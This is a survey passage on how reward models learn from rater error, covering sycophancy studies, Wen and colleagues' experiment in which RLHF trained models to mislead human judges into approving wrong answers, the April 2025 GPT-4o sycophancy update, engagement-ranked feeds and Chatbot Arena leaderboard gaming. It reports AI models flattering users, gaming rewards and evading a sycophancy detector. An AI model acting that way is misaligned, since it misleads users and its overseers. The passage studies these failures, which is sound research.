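The resulting policy also depends on which answers the reward model misjudges. Of two equally accurate reward models, one might confuse bad answers with terrible ones and the other excellent answers with merely flashy ones. A policy that has already stopped giving bad answers is affected only by the second kind of mistake. Wen and colleagues sorted answers by gold score and found that, for reinforcement learning, accuracy on test pairs of a top answer and a middling one best predicted the resulting policy's quality. For best-of-n, which optimised less strongly in their experiments, accuracy on pairs of middling and poor answers was more predictive.

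Finally, the labels may be wrong. In the antibiotics example, a reward model that scores agreement higher matches 62% of the raters' choices, and one that scores the correction higher matches 38%. Choosing the more accurate reward model would mean choosing the one that trains the worse policy. Wrong labels can't explain the weak correlations that Wen, Razin and Shang found, because their labels and final results came from the same gold model, which left no room for judgement error.

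With real raters it is harder to tell. In Lai's data, Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.0% on RewardBench 2, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.1%. On PPE-Preference, whose labels are chatbot users' own votes, the newer model scored lower, with 62.7% against 69.8%. Its choices may have differed from users' votes where the users were mistaken, or it may have been worse at predicting their tastes.

### What a better test would measure

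A better test would use the prompts that developers plan to train on, and would include answers from partly optimised policies as well as the starting one. It would also have many answers to each prompt. Wen and colleagues found this more predictive, even with the same total number of labels. The test would give extra weight to comparisons among the best answers and, where possible, take its labels from checking the facts.

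A better measure would also record how far apart the scores are. Shang and colleagues suspect that rankings alone limit what any measure can predict, because they contain so little information about the gold reward. One could add reward variance, which requires only a sample of the policy's answers, or calibration, which is whether a reward model that is 70% confident is right 70% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that well-calibrated reward models also tend to do well on RewardBench 2, but that a model can be good on one measure and poor on the other. That comparison doesn't test whether calibration improves predictions about policies.

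A test that predicts how well a reward model will train a policy would have to be repeated for each policy, because a reward model that works well for one may work badly for another. The test's designers would also need to check its predictions against many trained policies, including enough trained with good reward models to show whether the test can distinguish the better ones.

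## Experiments on rater error and what reward models learn from it

Raters' random mistakes largely cancel out as comparisons accumulate, so a reward model learns the errors that many raters make in the same direction.

### Errors that raters share

The contractors on the InstructGPT project agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, but that doesn't show how often the majority was right. Measuring that requires tasks with known answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had ten students with Python experience judge AI-written programs that the researchers could check with a large set of tests. (This is a different Wen from the one whose simulations compared reward models' accuracy.) The raters' judgements correlated at 0.63 with one another, but only at 0.49 with whether the program was correct.

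If the raters' errors were independent, their judgements would correlate with one another at only about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). The raters therefore seem to have shared many errors. Some of those errors may be mild, because a program that failed one test out of 34 counted as incorrect, and two raters could reasonably agree that it was nearly right.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that working conditions might also push raters in the same direction. Suppose raters pick the better answer 60% of the time when fresh and 40% of the time when exhausted. If exhausted raters make three-quarters of the comparisons, the better answer wins only 45% of them, and a perfectly fitted reward model scores it about 0.2 below the worse one. Collecting more comparisons under the same conditions would not help. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis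 but no data yet. Most public evidence of strain among such workers concerns content moderation, not the ranking of answers.

### What raters reward when a user is wrong

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset to find what raters tend to prefer. GPT-4 described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted raters' choices in 71.3% of held-out pairs, roughly matching the accuracy of a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

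A single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points, with everything else equal. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

A six-point advantage would outweigh only a small difference in quality. It gives the favoured answer a 56% chance of winning, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.24. But if two answers are otherwise equal, optimisation at strength t = 8 would multiply the odds of the favoured one by exp(8 × 0.24), which is nearly seven.

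There is less evidence on length and confident tone. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tom Hosking and colleagues in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, and one from the same year by Samia Kabir and colleagues in which the flawed answers were verbose. In another study they cite, a policy trained with a reward model that predicted the approval of Stack Exchange voters wrote longer, lower-quality answers. The cause may have been fit error, as in the pharmacy example, rather than a mistake by the voters.

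Sharma and colleagues also tested cases where the user is plainly wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a language model write persuasive answers agreeing with each one, keeping the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model used to train Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare correction explained nothing, so this comparison does not separate the effect of agreement from the effect of detail. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

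Similarly, crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging a stranger's conversation, so an answer that agreed with the user didn't flatter them, but sometimes they couldn't tell which answer was true.

Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling with up to 32 answers made the policy less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or accept a user's attribution of a poem to the wrong poet. Reinforcement learning made the poetry error more common and made feedback more flattering to users who liked the work under review. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so preference data can't be its only source.

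Agreeing with a user who is right is good advice, and a preference for agreement in general doesn't distinguish it from sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid as well as how far each answer agreed with it. They applied this to three datasets of human comparisons:

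| Dataset | Who judged | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | More minus less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate. On valid factual claims, the differences in the three datasets were +14.5, +14.2 and +4.1 points. The datasets diverged on mistaken claims about morals or relationships, where the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena voters seem to reward agreement with some mistaken claims, but it would be wrong to say that raters in general do.

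This affects the remedy. Raters who reward agreement only when the user is right are making no mistake, but a reward model may still learn from them that agreement is good and reward it when the user is wrong. That would be fit error, and more comparisons involving mistaken users would correct it. On moral claims in Chatbot Arena, however, more votes of the same kind would only reinforce the error.

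### Approval without correctness

In their main experiment, Wen and colleagues tested whether optimisation finds answers that people wrongly approve. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs. People then judged the answers to 250 questions from each task, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after training. Thirty-five experienced freelancers judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each question and access to the passage. Students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

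For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on the judgments of people who assessed similar arguments with no time limit, and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which is roughly how the students checked programs.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
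|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, model of untimed judges | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, model of Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

(The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. In the first, raters ended up doing worse than chance. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless. Models rewarded for actual correctness instead got better at the tasks, and their remaining errors misled raters far less often.

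Fit error alone wouldn't produce this pattern. If training had only found answers that the reward model overrated, people would have rejected them. Approval went up, so training must have found answers that exploited people's own mistakes. The programming result is weaker evidence about reward models, because a simple rule took the reward model's place. The experiment also used small models from 2024 and raters under tight time limits, and it doesn't show how much extra time would have helped.

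### Advice that people rate highly

There is rarely a pass-or-fail test for personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on such advice with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's voters had decided that the person was in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either affirmed the person's actions or agreed with the voters. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

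The sycophantic replies raised people's ratings of how far they were in the right by 62% and 43% in the two imagined cases, and by 25% in the live conversations. They lowered willingness to apologise or make amends by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. Neither effect changed significantly when the researchers made the reply warmer or told participants that a human had written it.

Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title covers two of the experiments and reports that participants in both rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

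These ratings are less clearly mistaken than the ratings of programs. A Reddit vote is only other people's opinion, and no outsider had judged the conflicts in the live conversations. But the two groups' conflicts should have been alike on average, so the groups can't both have ended up equally right about how much to apologise. At least one kind of reply moved people away from the better response. Ratings given straight after the conversation don't show which kind, because people gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise. The experiments measured intentions and didn't check whether anyone apologised.

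### When optimisation amplifies a bias

If raters favour a behaviour, how much more common will training make it? Shapira and colleagues give an exact answer for ideal optimisation with a KL penalty. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Let w be exp(t × score), the factor by which optimisation multiplies the answer's probability before rescaling. With all averages taken over the starting policy's answers, the new share of agreeing answers is the average of A × w divided by the average of w. Subtracting the old share, which is the average of A, gives:

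$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{\text{avg}(A\,w) - \text{avg}(A)\,\text{avg}(w)}{\text{avg}(w)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A, w)}{\text{avg}(w)}$$

Because the denominator is always positive, agreement becomes more common exactly when its covariance with w is positive, meaning that it tends to go with higher exponentially weighted reward. The same formula works for any measurable feature of an answer, such as its length.

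For a yes-or-no feature that a share p of the starting answers have, the covariance is:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A, w) = p(1-p)\,\big(\text{avg } w \text{ of agreeing answers} - \text{avg } w \text{ of correcting answers}\big)$$

In the antibiotics example at t = 2, this comes to 0.16 × (20.1 − 7.4) ≈ 2.03. Dividing by the average w of 9.9 gives about 0.2, which is the rise in agreement from 20% to 40%. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the policy agrees half the time and close to zero when it almost never agrees. Weak optimisation therefore increases agreement only slightly if the starting policy reliably corrects users.

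When t is small, exp(t × score) is close to 1 + t × score. The change is then approximately:

$$t \times p(1-p) \times (\text{average score of agreeing answers} - \text{average score of correcting answers})$$

Under weak optimisation, then, it is enough to compare two average rewards.

If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the reward model fits perfectly, the difference between those averages equals the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one. Agreeing answers can therefore have the lower average score even if they win most comparisons. Suppose all correcting answers score 0. Nine-tenths of the agreeing answers are polished and beat a correction 60% of the time, so they score log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The other tenth are crude flattery and win 1% of the time, so they score log(0.01/0.99) ≈ −4.60. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average score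 is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09.

At strengths below about t = 0.1, optimisation very slightly reduces agreement, mostly by removing the crude flattery. Stronger optimisation favours the polished answers. If 20% of the starting policy's answers agree, the share rises to 25% at t = 1 and 53% at t = 4. A developer who stopped training below t = 0.1 could wrongly conclude that this reward model discourages sycophancy.

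A similar result holds for best-of-n. Let u be the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. That answer is selected only if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which happens with probability uⁿ⁻¹. If no two answers tie, the change in agreement is therefore n × Cov(A, uⁿ⁻¹). With n = 100, selection makes an answer at the 99th percentile 37 times as likely, but cuts the probability of one at the 90th percentile to about 0.3% of what it was. Whether agreement becomes more common then depends almost entirely on how common it is among the very highest-scoring answers.

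Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement with a false belief either because they hold it themselves or because, without holding it, they find a supportive answer kinder. If shared beliefs are an important cause, raters who judge answers to their own questions should be the most biased, because they share every misconception in the question. The Chatbot Arena figure for mistaken moral claims fits this conjecture, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

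### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All three gave agreement the higher score on a similar share of prompts, roughly 30–40%. This happened slightly more often when the user challenged a previous reply than when the user only suggested an answer. Best-of-n sampling then moved sycophancy in the direction that the theory predicts.

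The best-of-n result is the more convincing of the two because a different policy wrote the answers, without instructions to agree or disagree.

The 30–40% figure is harder to interpret because a language model wrote the answers behind it under instruction, 64 to support the user and 64 to correct the user. The figure shows how the reward models score agreement when it is present, but is weak evidence of how often a policy would produce it. Answers written to be supportive may also sound warmer or more confident, and the reward models may have been responding to that. In one of the prompts, "What is your favorite color? I think the answer is Blue", the user has no false belief to correct.

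### A penalty on agreement

The penalty that Shapira and colleagues derive, the smallest that stops agreement with a false belief from increasing, has this formula:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{t}\log\frac{\text{avg } w \text{ of agreeing answers}}{\text{avg } w \text{ of correcting answers}}\right\}$$

This produces a policy that agrees no more often than the starting policy. Of all such policies, it is the closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary RLHF, so the rest of its behaviour changes as little as possible.

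The right penalty depends on the strength of optimisation. In the example with polished and crude flattery, it is zero below about t = 0.1, 0.30 at t = 1 and 0.38 at t = 4. Calculating it separately for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds the average level of agreement steady. This penalty would be too large for some prompts and too small for others.

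The penalty doesn't push agreement below its starting level, and it doesn't change the mix of agreeing answers that optimisation produced. At t = 4, 20% of answers would still agree with the user, and nearly all of those would be the polished kind that raters find hardest to resist.

Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. That result supports the general approach, but not the claim that the minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one would.

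### Giving less weight to comparisons that look biased

Developers can also intervene earlier, when they fit the reward model. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, replace the usual fixed rationality parameter with a separate β for each comparison. A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then:

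$$\beta = \text{logistic}(k(\theta - D))$$

The threshold θ sets how suspicious a choice must be before it loses weight, and k sets how sharply the weight falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets a β of 0.018.

D depends on both the question and the answer the rater chose. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, which can't be more likely than the first. A rater who picks the first has avoided this error, so that choice should keep its full weight.

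Suppose raters choose the biased answer over the right one three times out of four. With β fixed at 1, the reward model scores the biased answer log 3 ≈ 1.1 above the right one. Fixing β at 0.5 only rescales the scores, doubling the gap to 2.2. If β is instead 0.018 for the biased choices and 0.98 for the sound ones, the loss is smallest when the right answer scores about 3.6 above the biased one.

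The ranking reverses when the number of sound choices times their β exceeds the number of biased choices times their β. The method therefore needs some raters to get the question right. If none did, lowering β would weaken the evidence for the wrong answer without providing any for the right one.

Horter and colleagues tested this on two datasets of questions designed to trigger cognitive biases. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy. CogBias has about 30,000 test cases covering 30 biases, of which they used 29. No human raters took part. The researchers paired each right answer with a biased one and simulated the labels, marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. They then trained a reward model and used it to train a policy, with these results for the language model Mistral 7B:

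| Share of right answers on held-out questions | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with fixed or random β | About 1.7% | About 9–10% |
| Trained with a β for each comparison | 67.6% | 49.2% |

Before any of this training, Mistral answered 42.4% of the CogBias questions correctly, so the method improved on the original model even though most of the labels were wrong. On BRU the improvement was 8.3 points, which was not statistically significant with only 21 test questions.

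The share of biased labels in CogBias had a large effect on the results. With equal numbers of biased and sound labels, the new method reached 82.7% and a fixed β reached 47.9%. With five biased labels for each sound one, they reached 53.5% and 1.8%. Another model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0% at a 3:1 ratio. Performance on a separate truthfulness test fell by half a point, which could easily be chance.

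Most of the benefit depends on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the method beat a fixed β by more than 80 points. For the four kinds it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the gain was at most one point.

On CogBias, the researchers also gave the judge 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversed its verdicts wherever they were systematically backwards. They chose k and θ by how well they separated right answers from biased ones. Both steps need questions with known answers. Simulated labels are also cleaner than real ones, because a real rater may choose an answer for several reasons at once.

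### Deciding what counts as a bias

Both remedies require someone to judge which choices are mistakes, and behaviour alone isn't enough to make that judgement. In the Linda problem, the rules of probability show which answer is wrong. Other biases on the list are harder to identify. For example, a rater who prefers advice to finish a half-built shed may be committing the sunk cost fallacy, or may want a shed enough to justify the remaining work.

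Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence works well for errors of logic and arithmetic but less well for preferences, because the method assumes that people hold true preferences underneath their biased ones. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden dispute that assumption. If a rater has no settled preference, a low β correctly gives the choice little weight, but the judge may still give full weight to the opposite choice because it looks more rational.

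Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human feedback with explicit rules or AI judges. Whoever writes the rules would then decide what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values for 20 that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy. The 20 included supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and few developers would think to question an instruction to be supportive. They trained a small language model using grading instructions that either emphasised or played down each value. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising the values had produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. This effect is modest given that the values were chosen as likely to favour sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

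### Answers that get past the detector

Because the agreement penalty is part of the reward, training pushes the policy towards any agreement that the detector misses. In the antibiotics example, suppose the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten, perhaps because the agreement is only implied. At t = 8 with the 0.5 penalty, 61% of answers would agree with the user, compared with 20% under a perfect detector. Shapira and colleagues warn about this problem, noting that people often convey a stance through selective framing, which is hard to tell from neutrality.

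Detectors that work well on artificial cases can also fail on natural ones. Wen and colleagues tested a method for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at catching flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on errors that ordinary RLHF had produced.

The judge that sets β is less exposed to optimisation, because it assesses the raters' choices before the policy is trained and never scores the policy's answers. Horter and colleagues added random noise to the judge's estimates and found that the adjusted weights still did more good than harm when its accuracy fell to 57%. Random noise is a mild test, however, because the errors an optimiser exploits are all in the same direction. Developers often collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers, which by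 then will include some that please raters for bad reasons. If the judge also rates such an answer as sound, the comparisons it wins will be used to train the next reward model with a β close to 1.

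## Deployed systems trained or ranked on what users approve

Users of a deployed product act as raters, and their approval can determine both how a model is trained and whether it is released. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April, changed its system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

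### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory.

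Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests and A/B test both looked good. In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version while the company tracked their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they mostly worried about tone and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no launch test measured it. The company went with the users' response over the testers' unease, which it later described as "the wrong call".

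OpenAI is much less sure of the cause than of what it tested and decided. Its "early assessment" was that the changes had each looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to the problem in combination. It believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had given a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account compares models trained with and without the thumbs signal, so the signal's own effect is unknown.

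Changes could each pass when tested alone but fail when combined. Suppose the combined reward scores an agreeing answer 0.3 below a correcting one, and each of three changes raises the agreeing answer's score by 0.15. With any one change, the agreeing answer still scores 0.15 lower, but with all three it scores 0.15 higher. If 20% of the starting policy's answers agree, optimisation at t = 8 gives an agreeing share of 2% with none of the changes, 7% with one and 45% with all three.

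Users' approval in the A/B test suggests judgement error, as raters' approval did in the experiment on misleading answers. The evidence is weaker here because the update changed several things, and users may have liked the model for reasons other than its flattery.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when A/B tests look good. In its first statement, it said it planned to revise how it collected user feedback and to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not promise to stop training on that feedback.

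### Sycophancy in later models

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released later in 2025, with a reward aimed specifically at reducing sycophancy, according to a note in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026). *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models in simulated conversations and still found sycophancy failure rates from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Five of the eight failed about half the time or more.

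A simple instruction to prioritise accuracy cut the rate of sycophantic failures from 64% to 7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27% to 3% for GPT-6 Astra. But a developer who tracked only sycophancy would have missed that all eight models then failed more often in the opposite direction, by being too cold. The rate of these failures rose from 6% to 42% for Gemini and from 1% to 16% for GPT-6 Astra.

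Measurements of sycophancy depend heavily on how it is defined. Anthropic's audit for Claude Opus 5.5 counts unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports averages of 1.77 and 1.60 for the two models compared. A model could do well on that audit and still give in when a user keeps pushing.

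The evidence on whether sycophancy is getting worse is mixed. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend. Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more") describes a Stanford study that found sycophancy had grown, along with two other weaknesses. These findings could both be right, because Conlon and Schwardmann measured only first replies, mostly about economic decisions.

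### Platforms that rank by engagement

Social media companies faced a version of this problem before ChatGPT existed. Their systems predict which posts a user will click on, reply to or linger over, and show those posts first. This treats engagement as evidence of what users prefer.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform could fail its users even without the advertising motive that critics often blame. They compare such a platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

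Their model divides a user into an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2", and counts only system 2's gains as the user's welfare. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. While it is interested, an item is worth v on average, and every item takes up time worth W elsewhere. Once system 2 has had enough, the user leaves as soon as system 1 allows it, but each item has a probability p of pulling the user straight into the next one. A session therefore has a worthwhile part, averaging 1/(1 − q) items, and a regretted part, averaging p/(1 − p) items:

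$$\text{session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{net value} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the net value would be negative, system 2 keeps the user away from the platform altogether.

Suppose the items are short videos, with v = 1.5 and W = 1:

| Videos on offer | q | p | Average session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original selection | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
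| Interesting for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Slightly harder again | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The platform can measure session length but not net value, so when sessions grow from 5 videos to 6, it can't tell whether users have gained or lost. If it keeps making the videos harder to stop watching, sessions lengthen until they peak at p ≈ 0.71, where users gain nothing. A little beyond that, users quit.

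Compulsive content isn't always bad in this model. Suppose raising p also makes each video more enjoyable, adding 0.8p to v. Net value then rises from 2.5 to 3.5 at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p ≈ 0.86, where sessions are longest. Maximising engagement helps users at first and later harms them, much as the gold score rose and fell in the overoptimisation experiments. Here, though, the platform predicts behaviour perfectly, so the harm comes from judgement error. Kleinberg and his co-authors assume that system 2's preferences are the real ones, which economists dispute.

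### What Twitter users said they wanted

Surveys can show what engagement data leaves out. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter's ranking with 806 users in February 2023. For each user, the study collected the ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

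The engagement-based selection contained more anger than the most recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24), and it left readers feeling worse about that side. Readers slightly preferred the engagement-based selection overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less than the recent political tweets (by 0.18). Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that engagement ranking kept people on the site for longer, so for political tweets, at least, the ranking that held people's attention was not the one they said they preferred.

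The researchers then re-ranked each user's tweets by the user's stated wishes. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other. Ranking by stated preference could therefore leave people hearing mostly from those who agree with them. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided much of this problem, but doing so amounts to adding a value of the designer's own.

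The audit had only about twenty tweets per user to re-rank, half of them already chosen for engagement. It also compared tweets at a single moment, so it can't show how either ranking would change, over the long term, people's attitudes or what they post.

### The cost of steering the system

Users can resist by ignoring content they would regret engaging with. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead a user would have to plan for this to be worthwhile. In Shirali's model, the user decides whether to engage with an item, but impulse determines for how long. The platform is designed to prolong engagement and infers the user's type from what they accept and refuse.

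Suppose a calm playlist is worth 10 to someone who is working, while a favourite singer is worth only 8 but holds their attention for twice as long. Refusing the singer costs 8 now, in return for a better playlist later. When most of the platform's other users favour the singer, refusing pays only if the user's planning horizon, measured in recommendations, exceeds:

$$\frac{\text{value of the better item}}{\text{value of the better item} - \text{value of the tempting item}} = \frac{10}{10 - 8} = 5$$

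If the singer were worth 9, the horizon would have to exceed 10. Users who don't look that far ahead accept the tempting item every time, and the platform keeps recommending it. Users therefore have to look furthest ahead when the tempting content is nearly as good as the alternative, although the loss from each recommendation is then smallest.

A button for showing disinterest makes steering easier, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance, because the user can signal what they want without refusing the singer every time. If the singer is worth 8 and the nuisance takes away 1, the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. Shirali proves these results for users who know what each item is worth to them and a platform that knows how users behave, but doesn't test them on real people. The model also covers chatbots, and one of its examples is a therapy chatbot that keeps conversations going with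 reassurance and so delays the patient's progress.

### Leaderboards decided by votes

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking. Developers care where their models rank, so they can end up optimising for votes even when nobody trains a reward model on those votes.

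In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) examined 10,000 of these conversations from mid-2024, using a language model to judge which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. They scored each trait from −1 to 1 by how well it matched the votes, with 0 meaning no relation. Structured formatting scored 0.17, length 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and confidence 0.10. Admitting limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05. Longer answers may also contain more information, so these figures don't prove that voters reward length itself. Liking a well-laid-out answer isn't a mistake, but a preference for confidence is more worrying where voters can't check the facts.

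In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick while a markedly different experimental version competed in the Arena. Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions' answers to the same prompts and found that the Arena version's were longer in nearly every pair, and almost as often more enthusiastic and more heavily formatted. The comparison can't show how Meta produced the Arena version.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena in the month before the Llama 4 launch. The site let some companies test several variants privately and publish only the best result. Choosing the best of several scores rewards luck as well as quality, which is the regressional Goodhart effect. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models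 ranked between them, although the margins of error overlapped.

They also trained a small model on different mixtures of data and used a language model in place of human voters to judge its answers against a rival's. As the share of Arena data rose from 0% to 30% and then 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-style prompts rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, went from 66.5% to 64.4% and then 65.9%. The model won more often without scoring higher on MMLU, though the extra wins may reflect conversational skills that MMLU doesn't measure. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

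The site's organisers introduced a correction for formatting in August 2024 and one for sentiment in April 2025. Such corrections work only for traits that somebody has thought to measure, and they apply equally to votes from people who were swayed by bullet points and people who found them useful.

### What developers use besides preferences

Published training recipes suggest that developers have added to learned preferences rather than replaced them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) studied three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. All three learn first from example answers and then from preferences. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 add a stage of reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. In its account of GPT-4o, OpenAI likewise lists users' reactions alongside correctness and the Model Spec, but doesn't give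 their relative weights.

Rewards for style were still causing problems in 2026. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and other creatures for no good reason. The company traced the habit to a reward signal for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced only 2.5% of responses but two-thirds of mentions of goblins, and further training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company withdrew the personality, removed the signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and goblins became more common again. This looks like fit error, since the reward favoured something few users wanted, and people noticed it far more easily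 than flattery.

Checkable rewards don't require a model of anyone's taste. If the check is complete, they remove both fit error and judgement error. An incomplete check can still mislead, as when programs learned to pass the two simplest tests without becoming correct. Checkable rewards also can't help with unsettled preferences, because no program can check which of two poems someone wants.

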